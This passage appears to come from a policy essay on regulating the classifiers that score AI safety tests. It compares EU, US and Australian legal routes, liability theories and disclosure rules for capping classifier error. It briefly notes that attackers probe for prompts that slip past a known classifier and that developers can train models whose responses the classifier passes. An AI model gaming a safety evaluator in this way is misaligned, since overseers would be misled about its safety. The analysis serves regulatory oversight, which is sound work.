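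Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) explains why the audit does not prescribe a dataset either. Ofcom could not easily tell whether developers had run the test honestly, without extra processing to improve the result. This is a good argument against letting developers test themselves on a dataset they already have, but a much weaker one against tests that the regulator runs on data the developer has never seen.

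Some organisations wanted a firmer rule. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked for a robust standard and an independent evaluation of each applicant's evidence, partly because a false positive could wrongly link someone to terrorism or child abuse. In a separate debate about age checks on websites, the Age Verification Providers Association warned of a "race to the bottom" if Ofcom set no maximum false positive rate, because less accurate products are generally cheaper. A strict limit may suit the association's members, which sell age checks, but the argument applies even more strongly to AI safety tests, where a classifier that misses failures also improves the provider's result.

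### Accredited laboratories

A law can also regulate the tester. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* lists its requirements for validating methods, evaluating measurement uncertainty and reporting results. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, says accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation doesn't set an error limit for every test the laboratory might run.

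ISO/IEC 17025 defines a decision rule as a rule that describes how "measurement uncertainty is accounted for when stating conformity" (Lighthouse, *An Introduction to ISO IEC 17025*, 2024). Article 9(8) of the AI Act calls for probabilistic thresholds but provides no such rule. The upper-bound test in the previous section would be a decision rule.

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser gives them the same or similar items to test and judges their results against criteria set in advance. For AI, an organiser could send every testing company the same 500 responses, keep the human labels secret and publish each company's error rates. This would address Ofcom's concern about honesty, especially if the companies could not tell these responses from their ordinary work. Each company would still have to check its classifier on responses from the system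 it was hired to test.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Attackers can look for prompts that get past a known classifier, and developers can train a model to produce responses that the classifier passes. Viruses also change, but not in order to evade a particular test. The COVID-19 specifications offer a partial answer. They require antigen tests to cover relevant genetic variants, and manufacturers of tests for the virus's RNA to document regular checks against updated databases of its genetic sequences. An AI standard could require similar checks against new attacks, but they would have to be more frequent, and the organiser would have to keep some of the attacks secret.

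Labels cause more difficulty because there is no equivalent, for a piece of possibly unsafe financial advice, of the second laboratory test or later patient history that can usually settle whether someone was infected. The annotators in *DisaBench* reached an average kappa of only 0.31. A binding error limit therefore makes sense first for harms on which qualified people mostly agree.

AI systems also change faster than diagnostic tests. The EU's previous specifications for diagnostic tests date from 2002 and remained usable until July 2024, while a chatbot and the judge that scores it may both change several times in a year. An AI standard should therefore put the procedure in the main text and the figures in an annex that a regulator can update. It could also include an equivalent of a water meter's "rated operating conditions", the range within which the manufacturer promises the meter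 is accurate. A provider would declare the languages, attacks and model versions for which it had validated its classifier, and could not rely on results outside them.

### The legal routes compared

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | Standards bodies, then the Commission | First draft on accuracy perhaps in December 2027 | Mostly the provider, sometimes a notified body |
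| EU common specifications | Commission, with a committee of member states | Five years for diagnostic tests, plus a two-year transition | Mostly the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| EU guidelines | Commission | Probably months | Market surveillance authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts and the AI Office | About ten months for the first version | AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | In law, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
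| US federal bills | Congress | Unknown | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Australian legislation | Parliament | Government aims for early 2027 | A new regulator and independent evaluators |
| Australian procurement rules | Federal government | Probably months | The agency that buys the system |

**European Union.** Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. This route is slow because the accuracy standard has no published draft yet. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the terms of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if it also has no suitable standard to cite and expects none within a reasonable period.

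The standards bodies are late, so the Commission could probably satisfy the first condition. The second is less certain, because work on the accuracy standard has begun and the Commission may reasonably expect to cite it eventually. If it will not be able to do so until well after the duties begin in December 2027, it has a good case for acting. Specifications under Article 41 would have much the same force as those for diagnostic tests, since a provider of a high-risk system would have to follow them or justify an equivalent solution. Article 41 also covers the duties on general-purpose models, so the Commission could use it to define the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 mentions but does not name.

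Guidelines would be quicker. Article 96 lets the Commission explain how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems. It could state that a provider has not defined a metric under Article 9(8) until it has fixed which classifier it will use and measured that classifier's errors. Courts would not have to accept this reading, but market surveillance authorities would probably follow it. For general-purpose models, the next version of the Code of Practice could include an error limit, though it would apply only to companies that sign.

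**United States.** Illinois offers the clearest opportunity to make the standard binding. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models. If the audit rules don't specify an error rate, the auditor can do little more than check that a developer followed its own procedures, which may not mention the classifier. A more thorough auditor could ask for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and relabel a random sample of responses.

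*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already includes NIST and its measurement specialists. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act offers the most direct way to impose an error limit, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model and the regulator could refuse results from an unvalidated classifier. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could label responses themselves, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least likely of the three to lead to a limit, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

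The mandatory standards that the Australian government promised in July 2026 could include a rule on scoring, but the government would have to answer objections that helped defeat its earlier proposal. Yoo (2026) recounts them in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*. In October 2024, the Productivity Commission argued that rules based on typical uses and harms would be either ineffective, because the harms are unknown, or too restrictive. It wanted regulators to compare AI with real alternatives instead of aiming for zero risk.

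A limit on classifier error largely avoids these objections, because it restricts how companies measure a system, not how they use it. Yoo favours flexible standards that differ between industries, but says a good standard includes transparent validation methods and stated levels of acceptable risk. Starting with procurement would be quicker. The Digital Transformation Agency could add a classifier check to the tests that federal agencies "must" carry out, and agencies could write the same check into their contracts. This would bind only suppliers to government, but they would have little reason to keep a worse classifier for their other customers.

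### Whether liability law already covers bad scoring

In its memo, Failure-First argues that companies may already be liable for relying on an unreliable classifier. For the United States, it cites a rule on negligent misrepresentation from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that courts often follow. Under this rule, a business that fails to take reasonable care and gives others false information to guide their transactions is liable for the financial losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it. For Australia, the memo cites *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council*, a 1981 case in which a council was held liable for carelessly giving wrong information about a property. The EU has no general rule of this kind, so a claimant there would depend on national law.

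This theory fits false alarms fairly well. If a testing firm used a keyword classifier to report an 80% attack success rate, and its client then spent a large sum on unnecessary safeguards, the client would have a financial loss and a plausible claim. A claim is harder to make if nothing has gone wrong yet, and the memo does not settle whether a claimant could win without an actual loss.

The memo's second argument concerns product liability. Under a new EU directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. (The memo cites this as Article 6, but it is Article 7 in the adopted directive.) A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Failure-First says this defence is weaker for manufacturers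 that used keyword scoring, because model judges have been commercially available since at least 2024.

The memo's main evidence is about the wrong kind of error for this argument. Its 79.9% figure concerns false alarms, which make a product seem less safe than it is and do not cause injuries. An injured claimant would need evidence of missed failures, and would have to show that a better classifier would have caught the one that caused the injury. The memo recognises that missed failures carry the greater legal risk, but does not measure them.

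Failure-First also expects too much from publishing its 79.9% figure. It says that once the figure is public, anyone who uses keyword scoring for important safety tests should know that the method is unreliable. A court might give little weight to a figure from a company that sells safety assessments, especially when no human labels support it. The wider research on refusal phrases is better evidence, but a defendant could point out that researchers still publish results based on phrase matching, and common practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable care.

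Consumer law may offer the easiest case. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade even when it is unintentional, so an advertised "95% safety rate" could be unlawful if the company left out a known weakness in the scoring. US securities fraud is harder to prove because it requires intent or recklessness. According to the memo, there was no known securities enforcement action against an AI company for misrepresenting safety metrics as of March 2026. None of the authorities the memo cites deals with the scoring of an AI test, so the whole argument is a prediction about what courts would do.

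Even a successful claim would come after the loss, and would not set a numerical limit for the next provider to meet. A binding standard would make such claims easier to decide, because a court could check whether a company's classifier met the published limit. Under the new EU directive, courts also presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

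### Objections to a binding rule

Paskov and colleagues warned that a rigid standard could do more harm than having no standard while the science of evaluation is changing quickly. This concern is serious for contested harms, where a numerical limit would suggest precision that the labels don't have. But regulators set limits in other young fields. The Commission adopted its COVID-19 specifications in July 2022, about two and a half years after the disease appeared. It accepted modest sensitivity for rapid tests and told manufacturers to use reference materials for antigen tests "as soon as available". An AI standard could start with low limits for the clearest harms and leave some entries blank.

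Once regulators set a numerical limit, companies will try to meet it as cheaply as they can. The rules on sampling and disclosure described earlier make this harder, and a regulator can relabel some responses itself. A limit on error is harder to game than a rule that names a particular classifier, because it applies to new responses each time.

The cost would burden small companies most. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interview sessions with companies and civil society organisations about the AI Act, and a workshop with 15 participants. It reports concerns about duplicate paperwork, high compliance costs and a disproportionate burden on smaller firms. The sample was small and the German AI Association supported the study, but the heavier burden on smaller firms is hard to dispute, because a validation exercise costs about the same whether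 a company has ten customers or ten million.

The cost need not be very high for ordinary harms. If two people each label 400 responses and take two minutes per response, the work takes about 27 hours, plus time for training and disputed cases. Labelling would cost far more in biology or cybersecurity, where it requires experts. Hacker and colleagues recommend performance-based criteria instead of rigid provisions, along with financial and technical support for smaller firms. A limit on classifier error is a performance-based criterion, and public bodies could pay for definitions, training material and proficiency tests that every firm could use. Exempting small firms would be worse, because a missed failure does as much harm in a small company's product as in a large one's.

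Another worry is that companies will write a weak standard for themselves. They supply many of the specialists on standards committees, and the European Ombudsman has asked for more transparency about how the AI standards are drafted. The diagnostic tests show that a public authority can overrule industry when it controls the text, which is an argument for using Article 41 if the harmonised standard leaves out classifier error. Companies' interests also differ, because firms with accurate classifiers would gain from a strict limit, as the age-check providers evidently expected to.

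### Disclosure or a fixed minimum

A duty to disclose error rates is easier to adopt than a minimum, because nobody has to agree on a number first. It also suits contested harms, for which a provider can publish a range. But disclosure only helps if someone reads the figures and uses them. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, and the system's true failure rate is 6%. The measured rate would be about 4.5%. A customer looking for a rate below 5% would accept the system unless they used the disclosed error rates to correct the measured one.

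The upper-bound rule from the previous section solves this problem, because under it a poor classifier mostly disadvantages the provider that uses it. If every result had to pass this rule, a separate minimum might seem unnecessary.

A minimum still helps when a classifier's error rates differ between the labelled set and the real test. Suppose the true rate is 6%, and the sensitivity of the same classifier falls from 60% on the labelled set to 40% on a new type of attack. The corrected rate would be about 4.0%. If a better classifier fell by the same 20 points, from 95% to 75%, the corrected rate would be about 4.7%, which is still too low but closer to the true rate.

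The best arrangement is probably to require disclosure and the upper-bound rule for every safety test that supports a legal claim of compliance, and to add minimum sensitivity and specificity for overt harms such as help with violence. The disclosure duty should start first. The Commission let manufacturers of diagnostic tests follow the new specifications voluntarily for two years, and a similar period would give AI providers time to build their labelled sets. It would also give regulators error rates from many real tests. They would need these to set sensible minimums, and no public body has yet collected them.
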